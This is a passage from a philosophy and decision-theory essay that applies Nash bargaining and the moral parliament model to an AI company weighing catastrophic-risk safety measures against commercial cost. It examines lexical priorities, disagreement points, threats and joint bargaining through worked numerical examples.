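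The delegate's preferences are still orderly. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, by Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, describes the versions of expected utility theory that result from weakening this axiom. Each option has a list of numbers to compare in order instead of a single number, like the separate safety and satisfaction scores in Lee-Stronach's speed-limit example. If protecting private data scores 1 on the second tier, A scores (50, 1), B scores (50, 0) and C scores (30, 0). But the Nash formula can't handle a list, because it raises one number to a power and multiplies it by another.

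The modeller also cannot compress the list into one number if both tiers vary continuously. Each level of risk would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the second-tier scores possible at that level, and the stretches could not overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that no other stretch contains. There are more levels of risk than fractions, so the levels cannot all have their own stretch.

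The company has only sixteen packages, so the modeller could number them from worst to best, but those numbers would not reflect how the delegate ranks gambles. The modeller could change the gaps between the numbers without changing the order, and each change could lead the Nash formula to pick a different package.

### Giving safety a very large weight

The simplest fix is to approximate the lexical delegate with an ordinary one that gives safety a very large weight. Suppose it gives a package 1,000 for each point of risk the package cuts and at most 100 for everything on its second tier. Packages with different risk cuts differ by at least 10 points of risk, which is 10,000 on this scale, so the delegate ranks all sixteen packages exactly as a lexical delegate would.

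Approximating lexical priority with a large weight fails for gambles. Outside testing is worth 30,000, so a 1 in 400 chance of losing it is an expected loss of 75. The weighted delegate would accept that chance in exchange for everything it wanted on its second tier, but a lexical delegate would refuse. A larger weight makes the acceptable chance smaller but never reduces it to zero. The approximation therefore misrepresents a theory that forbids the trade in principle, though it is adequate for one on which safety is merely very important.

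The delegate's large weight on safety would let it dominate the parliament under MEC, but not under the Nash bargaining solution. If the risk cut and the cost were on a common scale, with each point of risk cut worth W points of cost, MEC would maximise 0.2 × W × risk cut + 0.8 × (100 − cost). For any W above about 10.7, the company would have to adopt all four measures, including not training the next model. The Nash bargaining solution is scale-invariant, so the company adopts testing and the delay whether the weight is one or a million.

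### Bargaining on one tier at a time

The modeller can instead keep the priority exact and bargain only over the first tier, using the second to break ties. The company in effect did this to arrive at a risk cut of 50. But exact ties in the product are rare, so the second tier almost never has any influence. Testing with the delay and testing with stronger security remove the same amount of risk, but the commercial delegate loses 6 fewer points with the delay. The delay therefore has the higher product, however much the non-endangerment delegate cares about private data. The commercial delegate wins every second-tier dispute in which it has a stake. A lexical delegate would give up its whole second tier for a little more safety, but here it loses those disputes without getting any more safety in return.

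A fairer version has two stages. The delegates first bargain over how much of the avoidable risk to remove and settle on 50%. Then they bargain over the second tier, considering only packages that remove that much. The two serious candidates are testing with the delay, which the commercial delegate prefers, and testing with stronger security, which the non-endangerment delegate prefers. By Proposition 1, the outcome is a lottery with an 80% chance of the delay and a 20% chance of stronger security. Its expected cost is 9.2.

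Both delegates would do better if the company adopted testing and the delay for certain and added stronger security with a probability of 5%. The expected risk cut would rise from 50 to 51, and the expected cost would fall from 9.2 to 8.6. Private data would be less likely to be protected, but the non-endangerment delegate would accept any such loss for an extra point of safety. The two-stage method therefore violates Pareto optimality, because it rules out trades in which a lexical delegate gives up second-tier goods for first-tier ones. It avoids the problem when there is nothing left to gain on the first tier. For example, if every available package already satisfies a threshold holder, the delegates can safely bargain over the second tier alone.

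In related work, *A Lexicographic Arbitration Model* (Encarnacion, 1981) proposes a settlement for parties with lexicographic preferences and shows that it is the only one to satisfy five conditions, four analogous to Nash's and a new one called "nonfavoritism". A later version, *Lexicographic Group Decision* (Encarnacion, 1990), reaches a solution by applying Pareto optimality repeatedly. If the solution is unique, modified Nash conditions characterise it. In the company's case, Pareto optimality alone would not settle the choice. Even without the second tier, six of the sixteen packages are Pareto optimal, with risk cuts ranging from 0 to 100, and the delegates disagree about all of them.

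### Objections and counter-objections

Nash's rule can also be stated without utilities, in terms of objections to a proposed agreement. In *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992) define the solution as an agreement y for which every objection can be countered. A bargainer objects by proposing another agreement x and accepting a probability 1 − p that the talks collapse. The objection is worth making if that bargainer prefers x with probability p, and disagreement otherwise, to y for certain. The other bargainer can counter it if he would rather insist on y at the same risk of collapse than accept x for certain.

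For bargainers who obey expected utility theory, this is equivalent to maximising the unweighted product of gains. If disagreement is worth 0 to both, the first bargainer can object whenever p > u₁(y)/u₁(x), and the second can counter whenever p ≥ u₂(x)/u₂(y). Every objection therefore has an answer only if u₁(y)/u₁(x) ≥ u₂(x)/u₂(y), which rearranges to u₁(y) × u₂(y) ≥ u₁(x) × u₂(x).

The definition uses only preferences, so a modeller can apply it directly to a lexical delegate. Suppose the proposal is testing and the delay, and the disagreement point is the same as before. The non-endangerment delegate objects by demanding stronger security as well, accepting a 20% risk of collapse. Its expected risk cut is then 80% of 70, or 56, which beats the certain 50 from the proposal. The commercial delegate would keep 80 points of its stake by giving in, but only 73.6 on average by insisting on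 the original proposal at the same risk. It therefore cannot counter the objection, and the proposal fails.

The combination of testing, delay and security survives every objection, and it cuts risk by 70 at a cost of 20. This gives the delegate more than the weighted formula did, because the definition treats the two bargainers as equals and leaves out their credences. The modeller would have to add the credences to use this definition in a moral parliament.

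The second tier still has no effect. Imagine two packages that reduce risk equally and cost the same, but only one protects private data. The non-endangerment delegate can object to the worse package, but the commercial delegate is indifferent and may insist on it. The non-endangerment delegate cannot add pressure by risking a collapse, since even a tiny risk of one would mean some loss of safety. Both packages therefore count as solutions, although the one that protects private data is better for the non-endangerment delegate and no worse for the commercial delegate.

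When both bargainers are lexical, they can both end up with nothing. Glycopantis (2019), in *Two-person Bargaining with Lexicographic Preferences*, imagines two players dividing a dollar, each of whom wants first to minimize the other's share and only then to maximize his own. If both would get some money, either can propose reducing both shares, and both prefer this. If only one would get money, the other can threaten a near-certain collapse of the bargain unless that player accepts less, and that player prefers a smaller sum for certain to a tiny chance of the original one. The only division that survives is the one in which neither gets anything.

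This example shows that the definition can work without continuous preferences, but its deadlock comes from envy, because disagreement gives each player the best possible result on his first tier. The non-endangerment delegate has a strong reason to agree, since disagreement is the worst possible result on its first tier.

Lexical preferences also weaken another argument for Nash's rule. Economists have tried to show that self-interested bargainers would reach his solution on their own. In one model that Kıbrıs describes, two players take turns making offers, and the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. With ordinary utilities, every finite game between two players with opposite interests has an equilibrium if the players can choose at random.

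Fishburn, in *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, shows that lexicographic utilities remove this guarantee. In one of his games, player 1 chooses top or bottom and player 2 chooses left or right. Player 1 gets one point on the first tier from top and left, one point on the second tier from bottom and right, and nothing from the other combinations. Player 2's preferences are the reverse of player 1's. If there is any chance that player 2 will choose left, player 1 must choose top. Player 2 then does best to choose right for certain. But player 1 now has nothing to gain on the first tier and switches to bottom, so player 2 switches to left and the cycle repeats. Choosing at random does not end the cycle.

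Until then, many game theorists had believed that lexicographic utilities caused no trouble. Fishburn concluded that without continuity, game theory was "rather barren". His examples show that a modeller cannot assume an equilibrium exists, but they are games of pure conflict, so a bargaining game between the company's two delegates might still have one. The lack of a guaranteed equilibrium matters less for a moral parliament than for a model of real negotiations, because the delegates are imaginary and nobody needs to predict what they would do.

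### Using only the order of preferences

A rule that used only each delegate's ranking of the options could easily handle a second tier. But Lloyd Shapley proved in 1969 that, for two bargainers with a continuous range of options, every such rule either always gives one bargainer everything or always ends in disagreement.

Kıbrıs illustrates the proof with two bargainers whose best agreements give them utilities that add up to 1. Suppose a rule gives them 0.25 and 0.75. If only the rankings matter, one may replace the first bargainer's utility u with √u and the second's with 1 − √(1 − u), since both changes preserve the order. The new utilities of the best agreements still add up to 1, so the rule faces the same problem and must again give 0.25 and 0.75. But the agreement it originally chose now has utilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Only the two extremes and disagreement avoid this contradiction.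 The result does not hold for three or more bargainers or for a finite list of options. For two bargainers with a continuous range, a rule needs more information than the rankings of the agreements. Rubinstein and colleagues use preferences over the risk of collapse. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, avoid preferences over lotteries and choose the agreement most likely to succeed. A modeller would then have to decide how likely an imaginary delegate is to accept each agreement.

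Lloyd proposes a rule called Position Maximin, which uses the list of possible agreements as well as the delegates' rankings. It considers only Pareto optimal agreements that every delegate ranks at least as high as disagreement. A delegate's satisfaction with an agreement is the fraction of these agreements that the delegate ranks no higher than that one, counting the agreement itself. The rule picks the agreement that gives its least satisfied delegate the highest satisfaction.

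In Lloyd's example, three agents choose between X, Y and Z, and all prefer any of the three to disagreement. The first agent ranks them X, Y, Z; the second, Z, Y, X; and the third, Y, X, Z.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Second agent | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Third agent | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Lowest satisfaction | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Y wins. The agents could find it by each listing their favourite option, then adding their next choice each round until one option was on every list. Here, Y would be on every list by the second round.

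This calculation doesn't use credences, so they have to enter through the disagreement point. In Lloyd's theory, if the delegates make no deal, a lottery weighted by credence picks one of them to decide. The company would then have a 20% chance of adopting all four measures and an 80% chance of adopting none, with an expected risk cut of 20 and an expected cost of 20. If the delegates can agree only on definite packages, three are Pareto optimal and no worse than this lottery for either delegate: testing alone, testing with the delay, and testing with the delay and security. The delegates rank these in opposite orders, so the middle one, testing with the delay, wins, with a risk cut of 50 at a cost of 8. The weighted Nash formula picked the same package, but this method doesn't need any utilities for the second tier.

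The second tier now affects the result, though perhaps too much. If the non-endangerment delegate cares about private data, testing with stronger security joins the list, and Position Maximin produces a tie between that package and testing with the delay. Moving from the delay to security is one step up in the delegate's ranking, and so is moving from a risk cut of 30 to one of 50. The rule gives both steps the same weight, although the delegate would never trade the larger risk cut for private data.

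The rule is also sensitive to how many versions of an option are on the list. If private data is left aside and stronger security comes in three almost identical versions, which remove 18%, 19% and 20% of the avoidable risk at costs of 10.8, 11.4 and 12, there are five possible agreements, with risk cuts of 30, 50, 68, 69 and 70. The middle one has a risk cut of 68, so the company adopts a version of the security measure that it would otherwise have rejected. For resources such as time, Lloyd avoids this problem by assuming that there is a natural measure, such as hours rather than the logarithm of hours, but a list of safety packages has no such measure. Lloyd adopts Position Maximin only tentatively and does not claim that it is the best rule.

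## Fixing what happens if the delegates fail to agree

The company's settlement on outside testing and a short delay depended on the modeller's assumption that failure to agree would give each delegate its worst result on the Pareto frontier. Neither moral theory requires that assumption. With the same measures and the same credence of 0.2, other assumptions can give the non-endangerment delegate anything from none of the safety measures to all of them.

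| If the delegates fail to agree | Risk cut | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery weighted by credence picks one delegate to decide (credence-weighted formula) | 34 | 3.2 |
| The same lottery (equal-weighted formula) | 50 | 8 |
| The company builds nothing | 100 | 100 |
| The company releases its next model as planned | 0 | 0 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give two reasons why the disagreement point matters so much. First, no delegate accepts a deal it considers worse than disagreement, so the point rules out some options. Second, a delegate that would gain little from a deal has little to lose by holding out for a better one.

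In ordinary bargaining, the disagreement point is what actually happens if the parties fail to agree. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes it as each individual falling back on an outside option. For example, someone who fails to sell a house still has the house. Moral theories have no outside option, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, because the bargaining between them is only a metaphor. The modeller therefore has to choose a disagreement point.

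### A lottery over who decides

The random dictator point is the credence-weighted lottery that Position Maximin started from, with an expected risk cut of 20 and an expected cost of 20. Outside testing alone is better for both delegates, since it cuts risk by 30 at a cost of 2.

The credence-weighted Nash formula now maximises (risk cut − 20)^0.2 × (20 − cost)^0.8. Testing alone scores 16.0, and testing with the delay scores 14.4. The company gets the highest score, 16.2, by adopting testing for certain and holding a lottery with a 20% chance of adding the delay. This gives a risk cut of 34 and a cost of 3.2.

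Measured from the anti-utopia point, the delay reduces the commercial delegate's gain by only 6%, but measured from the random dictator point, it reduces the gain by a third, from 18 to 12. The commercial delegate has less to lose from disagreement at the random dictator point, so it concedes less.

Many people dislike leaving moral decisions to chance. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether a 10% chance of pushing George in front of the trolley is acceptable, so they offer a variant in which the delegates bargain as if the lottery were real, but the decision maker carries out the most probable option. Under this variant, the company would adopt testing alone, and the non-endangerment delegate would lose its 20% chance of a delay.

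Kaczmarek and colleagues also use the equal-weighted formula, which multiplies the two gains without raising them to any power. Testing with the delay then scores 30 × 12 = 360, twice as much as testing alone, and no lottery scores higher. The reduction in risk rises to 50.

The argument for equal weights is that credence has already determined each delegate's chance of winning the lottery, so using it again in the formula counts it twice. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* supports this with an example in which one theory has credence 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the parliament can give them any non-negative utilities x and y with x² + y² ≤ 1.

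| Disagreement point | Weights | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | Equal | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| (0, 0) | By credence | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | By credence | 0.99 | 0.16 |

The participant mistakenly gives 0.98 and 0.16 for the second row and concludes that equal weights from the lottery point are better for the less probable theory. The correct figures are the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1, so the first two methods nearly agree, and the second is slightly better for that theory. The participant's figures are close to those in the third row, where credence counts twice and the less probable theory gets about half as much.

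But the same discussion contains a good argument for credence weights. A parliament with these credences has ninety delegates for one theory and ten for the other. Multiplying the gains of all one hundred delegates ranks the options the same way as raising each theory's gain to the power of its credence and multiplying the results.

Equal weights also make the result depend on how the modeller counts theories. Suppose the modeller splits the company's commercial theory into two identical copies, each with credence 0.4. This doesn't change the lottery, but the equal-weighted formula now multiplies by the commercial gain twice, which lowers the risk cut from 50 to about 43. "My favourite theory" has the same weakness. Equal weights are therefore reasonable for two clearly distinct theories, but unreliable when a theory has many versions.

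A lottery gives a majority some reason to negotiate, whatever the weights. Newberry and Ord make this point about their own voting rule, under which even a small minority has some chance of winning. If the more probable theory decided whenever talks failed, the commercial delegate would have no reason to offer anything. With a lottery, it has a 20% chance of losing its whole stake, so a small concession is worthwhile.

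### Giving one side a veto

The company could instead decide to build nothing until the delegates agree. In the example, this removes all the avoidable risk and the commercial delegate loses its entire stake, just as if the company had adopted all four measures. The non-endangerment delegate then has the best possible result on its first tier before talks begin, so it rejects every package that leaves more risk. The outcome is a risk cut of 100 at a cost of 100, even if that delegate's credence is only 0.001.

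If the model is released as planned when the delegates fail to agree, the commercial delegate can veto any safety measure. Every such measure makes the commercial delegate worse off, so a lexical delegate with nothing to offer in return gets no reduction in risk.

The commercial delegate would trade its veto over outside testing for anything worth more than 2 points. The non-endangerment delegate also has a veto, but it would not trade even the last point of safety for anything the commercial delegate offered on its second tier.

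The moral case for building nothing is that people who want to expose others to a catastrophe should need permission first. The case for releasing as planned is more practical, since a company whose safety committee cannot agree will often carry on with its existing plans, and a disagreement point should perhaps reflect that. But either default gives a delegate a veto regardless of credence, although a moral parliament is supposed to give theories power in proportion to it.

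One option Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list is to do nothing if talks fail. This does not help the company, because leaving the model untrained and leaving the plan unchanged both count as doing nothing. A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests using a typical person's life as the baseline, including kindness to family, white lies, a little cheating on taxes and no murders. This may work for an individual, but a company developing a new technology has no equally familiar baseline.

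### Satisfactory results or fair shares

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever disagreement point makes the bargaining theory's verdicts satisfactory. One of their tests is that an option nobody should want must not affect the result. For example, Abdullah runs a grants programme and is unsure whether animals matter morally. One of his four applicants proposes to research migraines by injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals. This proposal is terrible if rats matter, and no better than any of the others if rats don't matter. Abdullah should choose among the other three as if he had never received it.

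A badly defined anti-utopia point fails this test. Suppose someone adds to the company's list a reckless plan that saves no money and increases risk by half the avoidable amount, a risk cut of −50. If the disagreement point gives each delegate its worst result among all the options, the non-endangerment delegate starts from −50 instead of 0. It has more to lose from disagreement, and the credence-weighted bargain falls from a risk cut of 50 to about 31. The modeller can prevent this by considering only options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the reckless plan.

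Lloyd argues that the disagreement point should follow from what each theory is entitled to, rather than being chosen for its results. In his model and that of Kaczmarek and colleagues, each theory owns a share of the decision maker's resources equal to her credence in it. The theory's delegate may use that share however it likes, and makes a contract only if it expects to gain. If the delegates make no contracts, each spends its own share.

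Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Jane, who wants to give away her savings. She is equally torn between a theory that favours creating happy people and one on which creating people is wrong. Without a contract, half her money would go to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the two donations would cancel out. Malaria nets do some good according to both theories, so the delegates agree to spend everything on nets. The disagreement point is fair to both theories but wasteful, and the contract removes the waste.

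When the options cannot be divided, each theory instead gets a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to its credence. This gives the modeller a reason to choose the random dictator point whether or not they like the outcome. Such a reason is especially valuable in a company, because its leaders may be very satisfied with "release as planned".

The entitlement argument still doesn't settle what the non-endangerment delegate owns. If it owns a ticket, it has a 20% chance of deciding everything. If the company treats the commercial delegate's stake as a budget of 100 points, the non-endangerment delegate owns 20 of them. It could use 2 on testing, 6 on the delay and 12 on stronger security, which would cut risk by 70. This package is on the Pareto frontier, so the commercial delegate could not offer a deal that was better for both.

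Lloyd partly bridges this gap by holding a separate lottery for each indivisible unit of a resource. With many small units, each theory almost certainly receives close to its proportional share. A company that mostly uses money and staff time to improve safety is closer to the budget model, while one that faces a single decision about whether to release is closer to the ticket model. The same 20% entitlement leads to a risk cut of 34 or 50 with a ticket and 70 with a budget.

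### When an improbable theory gets its way entirely

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a condition for an improbable theory to win outright. Suppose that theory 1 is more probable and prefers option a₁, while theory 2 is less probable and prefers a₂. The parliament may choose either option or a lottery between them, and both theories prefer a₂ to the disagreement point d. The credence-weighted formula selects a₂ for certain if

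p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))]

The first fraction is what theory 1 would lose by conceding, divided by how much worse deadlock would be for it than conceding. It is small when theory 1 would lose little by conceding and deadlock would be a disaster for it. The second fraction is how much better winning would be for theory 2 than deadlock, divided by how much better winning would be for it than losing. It equals 1 if deadlock is exactly as bad for theory 2 as losing, and is smaller if deadlock is better than losing.

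Suppose the non-endangerment delegate has a credence of only 0.1 and the company must decide whether to spend $1 million testing a model for another week before releasing it. A large customer wants a firm release date by Friday. If the delegates are still deadlocked then, the company will release the model untested and lose the contract, for a total loss of $21 million. For the commercial delegate, deadlock is $20 million worse than conceding, or 20 times the cost of the test. For the non-endangerment delegate, deadlock is as bad as agreeing to release without the test, because the model goes untested either way.

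The left side of the inequality is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and the right side is 1/20 × 1, or 1/20. Since 1/9 is larger, the company runs the test for certain, even though its leaders have only 10% credence in the theory that requires it.

If the commercial delegate ranks gambles by their expected cost, the formula would make the chance of a test 21 times the credence, up to a maximum of 100%. A credence of 1% would give a 21% chance, and any credence above about 4.8% would make a test certain. With a random dictator point, a credence of 10% would give only a 10% chance.

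An ordinary delegate with the same preferences about the test would also win, so the non-endangerment delegate's victory does not depend on its lexical priority. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it unsurprising that a theory with a very weak bargaining position loses, but they acknowledge that this will not reassure anyone who thinks the result is fanatical.

The victory also depends on deadlock not being too bad for the non-endangerment delegate. Suppose deadlock led to a rushed release riskier than the planned one. If the extra risk were more than about 1.2 times the risk the test would remove, the inequality would fail, and the company would hold a lottery instead of running the test for certain.

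### One final offer

The Nash formula assumes that neither delegate controls the negotiations. Suppose instead that the commercial delegate can make one final offer, and if the non-endangerment delegate refuses it, a credence-weighted lottery picks one of them to decide on both the four safety measures and the company's ordinary business, such as prices and office locations. Ordinary business has no effect on catastrophic risk, and the non-endangerment delegate cares about it only on its second tier.

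If the non-endangerment delegate refuses a deal, it gets an expected risk cut of 20 and a 20% chance of controlling ordinary business. The commercial delegate can instead offer a 70% chance of outside testing and no say in business. This offer cuts risk by 21 in expectation, with an expected commercial loss of only 1.4. The non-endangerment delegate accepts because it values the extra point of risk reduction more than its 20% chance of controlling business.

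An ordinary delegate might instead value full safety and full control of ordinary business equally, at 100 points each. For this delegate, the lottery is worth 20 points of safety plus 20 points of business. To keep all the business decisions, the commercial delegate has to offer a risk cut worth 40 points, for example by adopting testing for certain and holding a lottery that gives the delay a 50% chance. The ordinary delegate wins almost twice as much safety as the lexical delegate because it also values the say in business that it gives up.

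The commercial delegate wants to offer the lexical delegate as little as possible, but there is no smallest acceptable offer. A risk cut of exactly 20 ties with the lottery on the first tier, so the second tier decides, and the lexical delegate refuses because it would lose its say in business. It accepts any cut above 20, so the commercial delegate could always do better by offering slightly less, such as 20.01 instead of 20.1. The commercial delegate therefore has no best offer, and the game has no equilibrium.

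This is easy to fix in practice. If the delegates can offer only whole points, the commercial delegate offers 21. If they can offer only definite packages, it offers outside testing, which cuts risk by 30.

The advantage shifts to the non-endangerment delegate if it makes the final offer. Suppose that control of ordinary business is worth another 100 points to the commercial delegate. Under the lottery, the commercial delegate would then expect to lose 20 points on safety and 20 on business. The non-endangerment delegate can offer it complete control of business in exchange for safety measures that reduce its score by up to 40 points. That is enough for testing, the delay, stronger security and a 25% chance of not training the next model, which together cut risk by 77.5. With the same preferences and disagreement point, the non-endangerment delegate gets a risk cut of just over 20 or as much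 as 77.5, depending on who makes the final offer.

### Commitment

Even when the commercial delegate makes the final offer, the non-endangerment delegate would do better if it could commit in advance to refusing any risk cut below 70. The commercial delegate would lose 20 points by agreeing to 70 and an average of 40 in the lottery, so it would agree. Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a negotiator who visibly cannot back down gains an advantage by leaving the other side to choose between conceding and having no deal.

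A lexical priority does not commit the non-endangerment delegate to refusing offers that it prefers to the lottery. It prefers a final offer of 21 to the lottery, and the commercial delegate knows this. To win 70, the non-endangerment delegate would have to be able to refuse that offer anyway.

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model how such a reputation for stubbornness affects bargaining. Each player might be an obstinate type that never changes its demand, and an ordinary player can pretend to be one. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares the model to a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will concede first. The equilibrium is unique but involves delay, which is wasteful for both players.

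Abreu and Gul also find that the bargaining procedure makes no difference if both players can make offers frequently, so making the final offer no longer gives an advantage. As obstinate types become very rare, the delay before agreement disappears. If there are also many possible kinds of obstinacy, the players' payoffs become inversely proportional to their impatience, so a player who is twice as impatient as the other gets half as much.

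This model is difficult to apply to a moral parliament. It requires doubt about whether a delegate is obstinate, but the modeller has written down the delegate's preferences and can show them to everyone. It also requires delay to make the delegates worse off, and it is hard to say how impatient a moral theory is. The modeller would have to invent both the doubt and the impatience, and these would shift power between the delegates for reasons unrelated to credence. If the modeller let both delegates commit themselves, one might insist on a risk cut of at least 70 and the other on a cut of at most 30. They would then always end up with the lottery, although both would have preferred a cut of 50 at a cost of 8.

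A modeller should therefore leave commitment out unless it is part of the moral theory. For example, a theory might hold that it is wrong to consent to any plan that leaves avoidable risk, even if refusing leads to more risk. Its delegate would sincerely prefer the lottery to an agreed cut of 21. But that theory is about complicity, and its first tier differs from that of a delegate who wants the lowest possible risk.

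### Threats

A delegate can also try to improve its position by threatening to do something it otherwise has no reason to do. Suppose the company is considering refunds for customers it has overcharged. The non-endangerment delegate has no objection to the refunds but threatens to vote against them unless the commercial delegate concedes more on safety. The LessWrong discussion raises the concern that delegates could threaten to vote "no" on something important so that others would be desperate to buy their votes.

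Lexical priorities make a delegate more willing to make such threats. Even if the non-endangerment delegate thinks refunds are a good idea, blocking them only harms its second-tier goals, so it will make any threat that has a chance of increasing safety. But it cannot credibly threaten to increase the risk of catastrophe, because that would harm its first-tier goal.

Suppose the commercial delegate doesn't care about catastrophic risk and threatens to adopt the reckless plan, which has a risk cut of −50, if it wins the lottery. The lottery's expected risk cut is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−50), or −20. If the commercial delegate now makes a final offer to release the model as planned, with no safety measures, the non-endangerment delegate accepts because it prefers a risk cut of 0 to one of −20. The threat has therefore eliminated the entire 20-point risk cut that the non-endangerment delegate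 could otherwise have expected.

The modeller is entitled to rule out blackmail, as Bostrom and Ord wanted to, because the delegates are imaginary and exist only to help someone decide what to do. A delegate's power to extort depends on how much harm it can threaten, not on how probable its theory is, so allowing extortion would undermine the reason for allotting seats by credence.

It is harder to write a rule that bans extortion without also banning legitimate trades. Property rights alone don't distinguish the two. In one of Lloyd's examples, someone wants to share embarrassing facts about another person, who pays him to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Lloyd presents this as an attractive feature of markets. But someone who had no wish to share the facts, and threatened to do so only for the money, could sign the same agreement at the same price.

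A better rule is to assume that, without an agreement, each delegate does what it would do if nobody could offer it anything to act differently. A delegate may then ask for concessions in exchange for not voting against refunds only if it would otherwise have voted against them anyway, and not if the vote is just a threat. The random dictator point largely follows this rule, because the delegate who wins the lottery chooses the option its own theory ranks highest rather than the one the other delegates most fear.

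Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the random dictator point is not well defined if a theory is indifferent between several top options and the other theories are not. The commercial delegate saves nothing by choosing the reckless plan over the planned release, so if it doesn't care about the risk, it ranks both first and can threaten to choose the reckless plan if it wins. The modeller can remove this threat by requiring the winner to break ties in the other delegates' favour, so that the commercial delegate must choose the planned release.

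The same requirement also limits the non-endangerment delegate. Suppose it has no opinion about ordinary business. If it could break the tie by ruining that business, its final offer could demand safety measures that lose the commercial delegate up to 40 points. If it has to leave the business alone, the commercial delegate risks only its expected loss of 20 points on safety, and the non-endangerment delegate can win a risk cut of at most 70 instead of 77.5.

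One participant in the LessWrong discussion suggests replacing the delegates' intelligence with a fixed procedure for accepting deals. The Nash formula already does most of this, because delegates can't change the result by making threats once the modeller has fixed the disagreement point. A modeller who uses it only has to ensure that threats don't affect where that point is set.

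## Bargaining over many decisions at once

The modeller also has to choose which decisions the delegates settle together. In joint bargaining, one agreement covers many decisions, so a delegate can give way on one in return for getting its way on another. In separate bargaining, the delegates settle each decision as if it were the only one. Philosophers call the joint setting a "grand world" and the separate ones "small worlds". The choice between them matters most to a delegate that cares about one thing above all, because in joint bargaining it can give way on every other decision.

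### What separate bargains waste

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who faces two unconnected choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has credence 0.5 in each of two moral theories, one utilitarian and one common-sense. On the utilitarian theory, killing the one is slightly better and reducing extinction risk is much better. On the common-sense theory, killing the one is much worse and helping homeless people is slightly better. The table gives the utilitarian score first.

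| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny settles the choices separately, each is between two options, so by Proposition 1 she flips a coin for each. Her expected score is then 0 on both theories, and she has a one in four chance of killing one person and supporting the homeless, which is almost the worst outcome on both theories. If the delegates bargain over both choices together, they agree that she should let the two die and give the money to reducing extinction risk. The utilitarian delegate gives up 1 point on the killing and gains 19 on the donation, while the common-sense delegate gives up 1 on the donation and gains 19 on the killing. The compromise doesn't depend on using the anti-utopia point, since Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, also reaches it from the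 random dictator point.

The coin flips don't take into account how much each theory has at stake. Without a common scale, we can tell that a choice matters a great deal under a theory only by comparing it with other choices under the same theory, which is impossible when only one choice is on the agenda. Greaves describes someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and marginally preferable, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. If dinner is the only issue, the Nash solution gives her a 90% chance of eating meat.

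The same thing happens to the AI company if the delegates bargain over each safety measure separately. Each measure gets a 20% chance, so the expected risk cut is 20 and the expected cost is 20. Both delegates do better with the joint bargain over the four measures, which has a risk cut of 50 at a cost of 8. Separate bargaining gives outside testing and not training the next model the same chance, although not training costs forty times as much for the same risk cut. If the delegates dropped the 20% chance of not training and raised the chance of testing to 40%, the expected risk cut would still be 20, but the expected cost would fall to 4.4.

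Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, treat this waste as irrational, relying on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose the theories and the decision maker all obey expected utility theory, and she never goes against a preference that all the theories share. Her choices must then maximise a weighted sum of the theories' scores, with the same weights every time.

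The outcome of a single Nash bargain always maximizes some weighted sum of the theories' values, but two separate bargains may require different weights. In one example, two theories first compete for a prize worth 1 point to each, then for a prize worth 2 points to the first theory and 1 to the second. The Nash solution is a coin flip each time. The first flip fits only weights that count the theories' points equally, and the second only weights that count the second theory's points double. Over both flips, the theories can expect 1.5 and 1 points. If the second theory took the first prize and the first theory took the second, they would get 2 and 1.

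Hänni and Popper conclude that Nash bargaining is not a rational way to make several decisions, but their objection doesn't apply to decisions that the delegates settle in one bargain. Under the anti-utopia point, neither delegate can lose by merging two-option contests like these, provided that each delegate's scores add across contests. If M is the most a delegate with credence p could gain, separate lotteries give it pM. Let x be its gain in the joint bargain. A small step from the Nash solution towards that delegate's favourite outcome cannot raise the weighted product. The step changes the product's logarithm in proportion to p(M − x)/x − (1 − p), since the other delegate gains nothing at that outcome. This expression cannot be positive, so x is at least pM. The non-endangerment delegate therefore gets a risk cut of at least 20, and the commercial delegate loses at most a fifth of its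 stake.

### Selling the rest of the business

In the bargain over the four measures, the non-endangerment delegate could only exchange one safety measure for another. It has much more to offer if the agenda also includes the company's ordinary business, which is worth another 100 points to the commercial delegate. The non-endangerment delegate would run this business differently on second-tier grounds, for example by giving schools free access to the company's products.

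At the anti-utopia point, the commercial delegate now loses 200 points, 100 on safety and 100 on business. The non-endangerment delegate concedes everything on business, because it loses nothing on its first tier by doing so. The commercial delegate's gain is then 200 minus the points it loses from the safety measures.

| Package | Risk cut | 200 − cost | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 30 | 198 | 135.8 |
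| Testing and a short delay | 50 | 192 | 146.7 |
| Testing, delay and stronger security | 70 | 180 | 149.0 |
| All four | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The company now adopts stronger security too, which brings the total risk cut to 70 and the total cost to 20. Security still costs 12 points, but that is only 6% of what the commercial delegate stands to gain from the deal, compared with 13% when business was off the agenda. No lottery over the packages does better.

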